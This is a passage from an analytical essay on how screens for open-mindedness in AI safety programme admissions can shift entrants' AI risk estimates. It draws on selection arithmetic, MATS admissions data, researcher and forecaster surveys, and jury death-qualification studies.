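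The formula assumes that marks are normally distributed and that average risk estimates rise in a straight line with marks. The second assumption could easily fail. Assessors might give higher marks as estimates rise from 1% to 30% but then mark down an applicant at 99% for seeming overconfident. The overall correlation would then be modest, yet a strict screen might admit a group concentrated around 30%.

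### An illustrative pool

As an illustration, suppose that the median risk estimate in a pool is 5%, which is −2.94 in log-odds, that σ is 1.5, and that the programme admits the top 10%. About two-thirds of applicants would then have estimates between 1% and 19%. If r is 0.3, the shift is 0.3 × 1.755 × 1.5, or 0.79. Adding it to −2.94 gives −2.15, which is a probability of about 10%.

| Correlation r | Shift in log-odds (σ = 1.5) | Entrants' median (σ = 1.5) | Entrants' median (σ = 2.3) |
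|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 16% | 28% |

The last column is there because a σ of 1.5 may be too low. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared AI models' answers with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in a 2023 survey. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A normal distribution in log-odds with a median of 5% needs a σ of about 2.3 to put its 95th percentile at 70%. Its mean would then be about 15%, close to the researchers' mean. The fit is rough because the distribution cannot reproduce answers of 0%, whose log-odds are minus infinity. But if applicants disagree as much as those researchers did, a correlation of 0.3 would triple the median instead of doubling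 it.

People who apply to AI safety programmes probably have higher estimates than AI researchers in general. The same shift of 0.79 would take a pool with a median of 20% to about 36%, a much larger rise in percentage points.

The correlation r for an openness screen may not be close to 0.3, because it depends on both the real link between openness and belief and the mistakes assessors make. Suppose openness correlates at 0.4 with risk estimates, marks correlate at 0.6 with openness, and assessors' errors are unrelated to applicants' beliefs. Then r is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and the median risk estimate rises from 5% to 9%. If a better test raised the correlation between marks and openness to 0.9, r would be 0.36 and the median would reach 12%. The more accurate test increases the skew because it selects open-minded applicants more reliably, and they are more likely to believe the risk arguments.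 Skew can also come from assessors who mistake agreement for openness, and a more accurate test would reduce that kind. A designer who improves a test without knowing which source is larger could therefore increase or reduce the overall skew.

### Why the entrants can still look varied

A screen can move the centre of a group's views a long way without making the group noticeably more uniform, so a programme whose entrants hold a wide range of views may still have a screen that favours believers.

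Selecting people by their marks reduces the variance of their risk estimates (the square of the standard deviation) by a fraction r² × i × (i − x), where x is the cutoff in standard deviations. When the top 10% get in, i × (i − x) is 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.28), or about 0.83. At r = 0.3, the variance falls by 0.09 × 0.83, or about 7%, which lowers the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.44. At r = 0.5, the variance falls by about 21%.

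In percentages, the entrants may even look more varied than the applicants. In the illustrative pool with σ = 1.5, the middle 90% of applicants have estimates between about 0.4% and 38%. At r = 0.3, the middle 90% of entrants have estimates between about 1% and 55%, so they still include sceptics and disagree widely.

A cohort of 120 chosen at random from this pool would include about 16 people who put the risk at 1% or less and 10 who put it at 30% or more. With the screen, it would include about 5 people in the low group and 22 in the high group. An organiser who meets those five sceptics could reasonably feel that the programme welcomes dissent, and couldn't tell from the cohort alone that random selection would have admitted about eleven more. To detect the skew, the organiser needs risk estimates from both applicants and entrants, and enough of each, since a cohort of 20 would be too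 small to reveal a shift of 0.26 reliably.

### Several screens in a row

Shifts in log-odds roughly add up from one screen to the next. Suppose an introductory course, a bootcamp and a fellowship each admit one applicant in five, so that i is 1.40, and each screen has a correlation of only 0.2 with risk estimates. Suppose also that each later programme's applicants are a random sample of those who completed the previous one. If the original pool has a median risk estimate of 5% and σ is 1.5, the median is about 7% after the course's screen, 11% after the bootcamp's and 15% after the fellowship's. If the fellowship compared the people it admitted with its own applicants, it would find only the rise from 11% to 15%, less than half of the total rise from 5%.

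This calculation assumes that errors at each screen are independent of errors at the others. If every programme asked the same essay question and marked it the same way, people who had passed once would mostly pass again, and the later screens would add much less skew. Using different assessors and questions at each stage normally makes selection fairer, because one assessor's mistake no longer decides the outcome. But if every assessor has the same slight preference for believers, that preference builds up across the stages even though the random errors tend to cancel out.

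The skew that arises before anyone applies may be larger than the skew from screening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate beforehand was in the 40–60% range. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a nearly identical question. Using the midpoint of 50%, the difference is 2.94 in log-odds. With σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, a screen would produce a shift that large only if it admitted about one applicant in 10,000.

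The groups also differed in ways other than choosing to attend. The audience answered more than two years later, by which time AI had advanced a great deal, and most of them were not AI researchers. Kestin and Soares had also added an instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. Even so, an event's title could plausibly affect who attends more than an interview affects who gets through. A call for applications that promises to "reduce existential risks" might have a similar effect.

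### What happened in one real selection

In its selection for summer 2026, MATS scored applicants from 0 to 100 on how they ordered AI risks, so the arithmetic can be tried on real applicants.

The figures come from 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, which MATS used in planning its autumn round. They are on a separate website, not MATS's own, so they need some outside confirmation. MATS's own site gives the same size for the summer programme, 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and also describes admissions in several stages. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%, which fits the 4–7% in MATS's published advice to applicants. These checks support the general picture but not the ordering scores, so a designer who wants to rely on the scores would need to ask MATS to confirm them.

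The outcome is whether at least one research stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda) put the applicant on its ranked list. Of the 189 people ranked, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list, so being ranked is not quite the same as being admitted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats ranking as the better measure because the number of offers depends on how many places there are.

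MATS divided the 2,199 applicants who had an ordering score into fifths. The last column is the number of applicants in each fifth multiplied by the share ranked.

| Fifth, by ordering score | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked | People ranked (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
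| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

Weighting each average by the number of applicants gives a mean score of about 68.6 for all applicants. Weighting by the number ranked gives about 77.0 for those ranked. The standard deviation of the scores is close to 19, so the shift is about 0.45 standard deviations. The highest-scoring fifth supplied 34% of the people ranked and the lowest 9%.

The correlation between score and ranking was only 0.139, which most people would call weak. It can still produce a shift of 0.45 because selection was so strict. Here a more general result helps, the Robertson–Price identity, which *Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives without assuming that anything is normally distributed. Give everyone in the pool a weight equal to their own chance of selection divided by the average chance. The change in the mean of any trait is then the covariance between that trait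 and the weight. When the outcome is yes or no and a share p of people are selected, those selected have a weight of 1/p and everyone else has 0. The shift, in standard deviations of the trait, then works out as

ρ × √((1 − p)/p)

where ρ is the correlation between the trait and being selected. For MATS, p is 8.6%, so the square root is about 3.3, and 0.139 × 3.3 is 0.45. The two methods agree.

The same formula reproduces the result for the fifty doubters and fifty believers. Belief and passing had a correlation of 0.30, and 55% passed, so the shift was 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.27 standard deviations. One standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points, so the shift was about 3.4 points.

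The first formula uses ρ, the correlation with assessors' marks. This one uses r, the correlation with the final decision, which discards most of the detail in those marks. If the streams had marked every applicant and accepted the top 8.6%, the marks would need a correlation of about 0.25 with the ordering score to produce the same shift. Using r = 0.139 in place of ρ in the first formula would therefore underestimate the shift by almost half.

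### Agreement predicted selection better than engagement did

MATS also asked applicants which kinds of AI safety programme, course or organisation they had been involved with, and counted the categories for each applicant. The analysis compares this count with the ordering score using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher value than a randomly chosen unranked one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that the count or score separates the two groups perfectly.

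The ordering score had an AUC of 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688). The engagement count had an AUC of 0.525, hardly better than chance. Length of involvement did somewhat better, at 0.597, but only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer. For comparison, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.712 for the composite. This much more elaborate skills score decided who advanced to the streams in the largest track.

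In this selection, agreeing with the organisation's view of which risks matter most predicted success better than having spent time on the subject. We would expect this pattern if a screen meant to find engaged people favoured people who agree. But engagement was measured by a count, which, as MATS points out, treats one serious research project like one weekend course. Such a crude measure predicts poorly, and a good measure of how deeply applicants had engaged might have done as well as the ordering score or better.

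Research skill may also explain part of the link. People with low ordering scores were less likely to advance, even though the composite did not include that score. One possible reason is that MATS adjusted the research component for relevance, counting experience that directly matched the streams in full and distant experience at only 60%. This would favour people who have worked on AI safety, who are also likely to know, or share, the field's usual ordering of risks. A screen could therefore favour people who agree with that ordering even if it includes no questions about risk.

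MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether the ordering score improves prediction once the composite is known. Among 791 applicants in the largest track who had reached the streams, adding the score raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.062, so the true gain could be zero or large enough to be useful.

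Roughly half of the fourfold difference between the lowest and highest fifths arose after a stream had shown interest in an applicant, so MATS's conclusion that most of the effect arises before the streams see anyone seems too strong. In the lowest fifth, 15.8% of applicants received at least some interest from a stream, such as an invitation to a work test or interview, compared with 30.7% in the highest. Among applicants who received interest, about 24% of the lowest fifth and 49% of the highest were eventually ranked. Applicants in the highest fifth were therefore about twice as likely to attract interest and, once they had, about twice as likely to be ranked.

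If the ordering score simply reflected research ability, the people selected would still agree more than the applicants did, but there would be a better reason to accept that skew. To find out, MATS would have to compare the score with fellows' performance, and it had no mentor ratings for the summer cohort when it did the analysis. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data from earlier cohorts accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test had predicted admission well in three cohorts but was almost unrelated to those ratings, and the same could prove true of the ordering score.

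Most importantly, applicants who order the risks the same way can have very different risk estimates. One might put loss of control first because it seems 30% likely, and another because it seems 1% likely and everything else less likely. Turning the shift of 0.45 into a skew therefore requires knowing how closely ordering scores follow risk estimates. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and risk estimates affect selection only through whatever the ordering score measures. The ranked applicants' estimates would then be 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.14 standard deviations, above the pool's. With σ = 1.5, that would raise a median of 5% to about 6%, and a correlation of 0.7 would raise it to about 8%. The correlation could also be negative, if the people with the highest estimates tend to order the risks in unusual ways. MATS could measure the correlation by asking applicants for a probability alongside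 the ranking and withholding that probability from everyone who decides who gets in.

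## What is known about engagement and belief in AI risk

To apply this arithmetic to an openness screen, a designer needs to know how strongly engagement with AI risk arguments correlates with belief in them. No published study seems to have measured risk estimates before and after such a screen. The MATS figures come closest, but they record how applicants ranked the risks, not how likely they thought each one was. Researchers have measured whether people who know the arguments worry more, and how much people's views change when they spend time on them.

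### Knowing the terms and accepting the conclusion

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training, work experience or publications in machine learning, about one in ten of those emailed. Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. One term was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

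People who knew this term better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated (correlation −0.23). Another term, scalable oversight, refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Suppose a programme scored applicants only on their knowledge of such terms and admitted the top 10%. In the illustrative pool with σ = 1.5, a correlation of 0.23 would raise the median risk estimate from 5% to about 9%.

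Even that may be too high, because much of the correlation could come from a handful of safety researchers. They made up about 9% of Field's sample, and most had taken part in the ERA fellowship, which screened for motivation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they also knew instrumental convergence better than everyone else by 1.5 standard deviations, the gap between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.18. The correlation among everyone else would then be only about −0.06. Part of the link Field found may therefore result from earlier screening.

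Knowing a term is also a poor measure of engagement. A researcher could think for years about whether AI systems will resist shutdown without coming across the phrase "instrumental convergence". In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most participants did not know the usual name for that idea.

In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented one argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and another that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Interviewees who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to find the arguments valid. Working at a highly ranked university was a better predictor of sympathy,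 with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these results may be flukes.

Gates also recorded whether interviewees said they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. This is a closer measure of openness than familiarity is, and it had almost no correlation with finding the arguments valid (0.01 for one argument and 0.10 for the other). If that held among applicants, a screen for willingness to revise one's views would cause little skew. But Gates did not ask everyone, and only 58 people gave a usable answer. Interviewees who thought human-level AI would never arrive seldom reported changing their minds, so openness and belief may be somewhat linked.

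### Selection and persuasion can produce the same figures

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. On this account, people who read the arguments tend to be persuaded. The same correlation would appear if nobody were ever persuaded and doubters simply read less. Suppose that a survey of 200 researchers gives these numbers:

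| | Believe the arguments | Doubt them |
|---|---|---|
| Have read them | 60 | 30 |
| Have not read them | 40 | 70 |

Suppose a survey finds that 60 of 100 believers in AI risk have read the arguments for it, compared with 30 of 100 doubters. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, and believers were twice as likely to read. Or perhaps only 73 of the 200 believed at first, and 90 people read the arguments for reasons unrelated to belief, such as a course requirement. About 33 of those readers would already have been believers, and the reading would have persuaded 27 more. A survey taken afterwards would give the same results in both cases.

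Whichever history is true, a screen that passes only people who have read the arguments admits a group that is 67% believers from a pool that is 50% believers. The history matters, however, to a designer who plans to give every applicant the same text. If reading never persuades anyone, the pool will still be half believers afterward. If the text persuades the remaining doubters at the same rate as before, about two-thirds of the pool will be believers, and a group of entrants with that same share will show no skew relative to the pool.

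Trust in the people making the arguments could also cause both engagement and belief. So could a taste for long theoretical arguments, since someone who enjoys them will read more of them and may find them more convincing.

Gates's interviews provide some evidence of persuasion. Gates contacted 86 researchers again five to six months after their interviews. Of these, 82 replied, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. However, a lasting effect could mean more doubt as well as more concern, and Gates had no comparison group. Researchers' sympathy for the arguments did not predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

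### Groups that formed around the subject

Risk estimates are much higher among people invited to a meeting for their work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

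The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who have already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. In the public discussion of the results, a critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of views. One organiser agreed that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The critic also thought that memos circulated beforehand had influenced the answers. The organiser doubted this because many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos.

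Inviting people from one cluster can exclude high estimates as well as low ones. Another participant in the discussion named several neglected groups, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The campaigners would probably have raised the average. The survey shows how concerned its respondents were, but not how much of that concern reflects who was invited, because nobody surveyed the people the organisers might have invited instead.

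The AI researchers' median of 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote in 2023 to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Critics argue that with a response rate of 15%, people who worry about AI could be heavily over-represented. According to Field, roughly 40% of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The true share would be about 18% if such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, and about 31% if they were one and a half times as likely.

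AI Impacts replies that most people did not know the survey would ask about risk when they accepted or declined. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents were also paid. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

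The survey's best evidence against response bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about AI's impacts. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts cannot have produced the headline figure. This does not rule out a smaller bias, since people who had thought little about AI's impacts could still have declined to take part for reasons related to their views.

Among AI researchers in general, having thought about the subject seems to make only a small difference to risk estimates. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% while their averages differ. Still, the link looks weaker among these researchers than in Field's survey, which had a higher share of people from a fellowship that screened for motivation.

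Differences in wording make it unsafe to treat the gaps between groups as pure selection effects.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before a talk, March 2026 | As for the AI researchers, assuming largely unimpeded development | None | 40–60% |

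The summit question did not mention AI, so an attendee's answer could have included the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. AI Impacts acknowledges a similar uncertainty about its results, since respondents may have been thinking of disasters well short of extinction.

### When doubters stayed for the whole discussion

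In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament in which people with very different risk estimates talked for months. It recruited 169 people, of whom Hadshar counts 80 as superforecasters and 89 as experts. Superforecasters are people who have predicted short-term events unusually accurately, and most have no special knowledge of AI. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in groups and could then revise them. They typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

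In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers think participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. An assessor who made the same mistake would think an applicant who put the risk at 1% was more unusual than they were.

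Some readers thought the doubters had not engaged enough. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in July 2023 that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that AI was only one of many topics in the tournament. The institute had already run a smaller project, in April and May of that year, that helps to answer this objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, and paid them by the hour to look for the sources of their disagreement.

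Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and other material that staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended. Participants then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views on a call. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The table shows how the groups' probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed over the eight weeks.

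| Group | Median hours spent | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

In log-odds, the gap between the medians narrowed from about 5.8 to 5.3. Not all of the narrowing came from the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing public and political response to AI risk as the reason. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their estimates as raised them.

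Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, the answers mostly matched. The sceptics could explain why AI systems might seek power whatever their goals, and the concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. But the sceptics, whose risk estimates were far below 1%, would clearly have passed a test of whether they had heard the arguments and could restate them.

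They would have had more trouble with an interviewer who wanted to know how seriously they took the risk. Some said they were concerned about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But an interviewer who knew only their low risk estimates could easily have thought them dismissive.

The result fits Trammell's prediction that most people made to hear every argument would remain unconvinced, but it supports the prediction only weakly because the sceptics were not chosen at random. The institute chose people whose forecasts in the earlier tournament had been below 1%, which excluded anyone that tournament had persuaded of a substantial risk. It also looked for people who explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Randomly chosen sceptics might have been less patient, but they might also have been easier to persuade. The larger tournament did not select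 people by their estimates of AI risk, but superforecasters are a rare group who like forecasting, and these had volunteered for months of it.

The project also found a difference that could link engagement with belief. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics generally wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Someone who gives little weight to theoretical arguments has less reason to spend time on them and less reason to accept them. Both groups also expected to learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

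The gap between the groups depended heavily on the question. When asked about the probability of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. A programme that asked applicants that question would find that these two groups mostly agreed.

### What the forecasters have concluded since

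Many of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and AI has advanced faster than either group expected. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with results on 38 questions. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

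The sceptics underestimated AI progress, which weakens their case. But superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with estimates of long-term risk. A programme therefore could not use a short forecasting test to find out whose risk estimates are right. If accuracy and risk estimates were also uncorrelated among its applicants, it could still use one to measure forecasting skill without favouring believers.

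More recent surveys suggest that events have moved superforecasters more than the tournament's arguments did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on its regular expert panel, 264 people rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. These ratings don't measure danger, however, and more superforecasters than experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

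The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, did cover danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, 70% against 62%, to a much smaller disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

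These results make risk estimates harder to use in admissions. A person's estimate can depend as much on how fast they expect AI to improve as on what they think of the arguments. Two applicants who judge every step of the argument the same way could give estimates that differ fivefold because one expects slower progress. Estimates also go out of date, so a skew measured with estimates from different years would partly reflect news about AI.

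### Before-and-after surveys and experiments

Surveying the same people before and after they hear the arguments shows whether their views change, which a single survey cannot show. At the Harvard talk by Nate Soares, Kestin and Soares found that the mean estimate of the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 increased it. The event lasted about an hour, including a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments.

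Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher estimate after the talk and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Persuasion would produce this pattern, since experts had already heard most of what Soares had to say. But the study had no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and 40 people who answered before the talk did not answer afterwards. Some of the audience may also have felt that a higher number was expected.

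Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with risk estimates. Self-selection in the audience could explain why this seems to conflict with Field's result. People who know little about AI risk and think it unimportant seldom attend talks about it, so the newcomers who came were probably unusually worried. Applicants to an AI safety programme could be self-selected in the same way. If people with little knowledge of the field apply only when they are already concerned, familiarity and belief will be less closely linked in the applicant pool than among AI researchers. A screen for knowledge would then cause less skew than Field's correlation implies, although the pool itself would already be skewed towards concern.

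Random assignment gives better evidence about cause because participants don't choose what they read. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Participants read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology and came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI that did not mention extinction.

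Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews. It could equally mean that five minutes of reading is too little, or that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, comparing only the final answers would reliably detect a difference only if it were about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still have missed a modest effect. Participants also rated only their agreement with statements, so the experiment would not have detected someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 10% while they continued to agree that researchers should be concerned.

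Other short interventions have had mixed results. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because people who have just read a warning may report more concern whether or not their estimate has changed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. However, someone who is unmoved by a headline, which takes seconds to read, has not yet engaged with an argument.

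Courses in AI safety would provide better evidence, because they take people who are new to the subject and give them many hours of reading. No provider seems to have published its participants' risk estimates from before and after a course. Such a comparison would have to use the same people at both times. Suppose that half of a class starts with an estimate of 5% and half with 25%, and that 40% of the lower group and 80% of the higher group finish. The average would rise from 15% among those who started to about 18% among those who finished, even if nobody changed their mind.

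## Screens for open-mindedness that selected on conclusions in other fields

American courts have screened jurors for something much like openness since at least 1892, and psychologists have studied the effects since the 1960s. A personality questionnaire and a branch of academic philosophy show how similar skews can arise in other ways.

### Jurors who could never vote for death

In a capital trial, the prosecutor asks for the death penalty. The jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty. If it convicts, it hears more evidence and chooses between death and imprisonment. Before the trial, the judge asks prospective jurors about the death penalty and dismisses those who could not consider imposing it, a process called death qualification. The same jury usually decides both guilt and sentence, so the people dismissed don't vote on guilt either.

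The rule was once much cruder. In the case behind *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the prosecutor removed nearly half of the prospective jurors under an Illinois law that allowed the removal of anyone with "conscientious scruples" against capital punishment. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Witherspoon's death sentence because the remaining jurors were unusually willing to impose one. The Court added that if Illinois had removed only people who would not even consider a death sentence, the state could have argued that the jury was "neutral" about the penalty.

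Illinois had in effect been screening jurors for endorsement of the death penalty, and the justices told it to screen for willingness to consider it instead. Under the new standard, someone who thought the death penalty unjust could still serve if they were prepared to set that belief aside and follow the law. A careful designer of an openness screen would want something close to this standard.

The justices left Witherspoon's conviction in place. He had also argued that people who accept the death penalty are more likely to find defendants guilty, but the justices found his evidence, a few early studies, "too tentative and fragmentary". They left open whether a later defendant could prove the claim.

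### Whether the remaining jurors convict more often

In *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984) tested the claim under the new standard. They recruited 288 adults in California who were eligible for jury service, mostly through newspaper advertisements. They asked each person by telephone whether they would consider voting for the death penalty in at least some cases, and 258 said they would while 30 said they would not. They also asked whether each person could decide guilt fairly, knowing that a conviction might lead to execution. They left out everyone who said they could not, since no court would let such a person judge guilt in a capital case.

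Participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour film re-enacting a real homicide trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed that the victim had attacked him with a razor and run onto the knife. Participants then voted privately for one of three degrees of homicide or for acquittal. Of those who would consider the death penalty, 77.9% found the defendant guilty of some form of homicide, compared with 53.3% of those who would not.

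The difference persisted after most participants deliberated for an hour in juries of twelve. In the votes that followed, 13.7% of the death-qualified jurors and 34.5% of the others still chose to acquit.

Both the people a court would have excluded and the death-qualified jurors said they would need to be about 86% sure of a defendant's guilt to convict. But the excludable jurors found the prosecution's witnesses less believable. On a seven-point scale, they gave a police officer who had seen the killing an average of 4.2, compared with 5.5 from the death-qualified jurors. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they believed the defence witnesses. A question about punishment had therefore separated people who would judge the same testimony differently.

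The difference of 25 percentage points is imprecise because the smaller group had only 30 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 43 points. The participants were also 93% white and came from a prosperous area around Stanford University. Earlier studies that Cowan and colleagues reviewed used other kinds of participants and usually found smaller differences.

| Participants and material | Whom the study counted as opponents | Guilty votes, everyone else | Guilty votes, opponents |
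|---|---|---|---|
| 200 students in Georgia, written cases (1970) | People with scruples about the death penalty | 75% | 69% |
| 211 company employees, recorded robbery-murder trial (1971) | People who could never vote for death | 45% | 33% |
| The same employees, recorded rape-murder trial | People who could never vote for death | 60% | 43% |
| 288 adults in California, filmed trial (1984) | People who would never vote for death but could judge guilt fairly | 78% | 53% |

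The difference among the students was not quite statistically significant, and the study of employees included too few firm opponents for a reliable test. But a 1971 Harris poll of 2,068 Americans found differences in the same direction for all four crimes it described. Hans Zeisel interviewed people who had served on real juries in Chicago and New York and collected 464 first votes. He grouped the votes by how the whole jury had split, to allow for the strength of the evidence. In 10 of the 11 groups, jurors without scruples about the death penalty had voted guilty more often.

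However, Konecni, Ebbesen and Hock (1996) found none of the expected links between attitudes to the death penalty and verdicts in the two experiments they reported in *Factors Affecting Simulated Jurors' Decisions in Capital Cases*. They varied the strength of the evidence and how horrifying the crime was, and participants' votes depended almost entirely on the strength of the evidence.

Attitudes might matter mainly when the evidence allows several readings. Cowan and colleagues chose their film partly because viewers could plausibly reach different verdicts. If attitudes do matter most in such cases, we should expect a similar effect with AI risk, where informed people read the same evidence very differently. But ambiguous evidence can't fully explain the conflicting results, since Konecni and colleagues tested cases of differing strength. Together, the studies make it likely that death-qualified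 jurors convict somewhat more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### A large gap and a small skew

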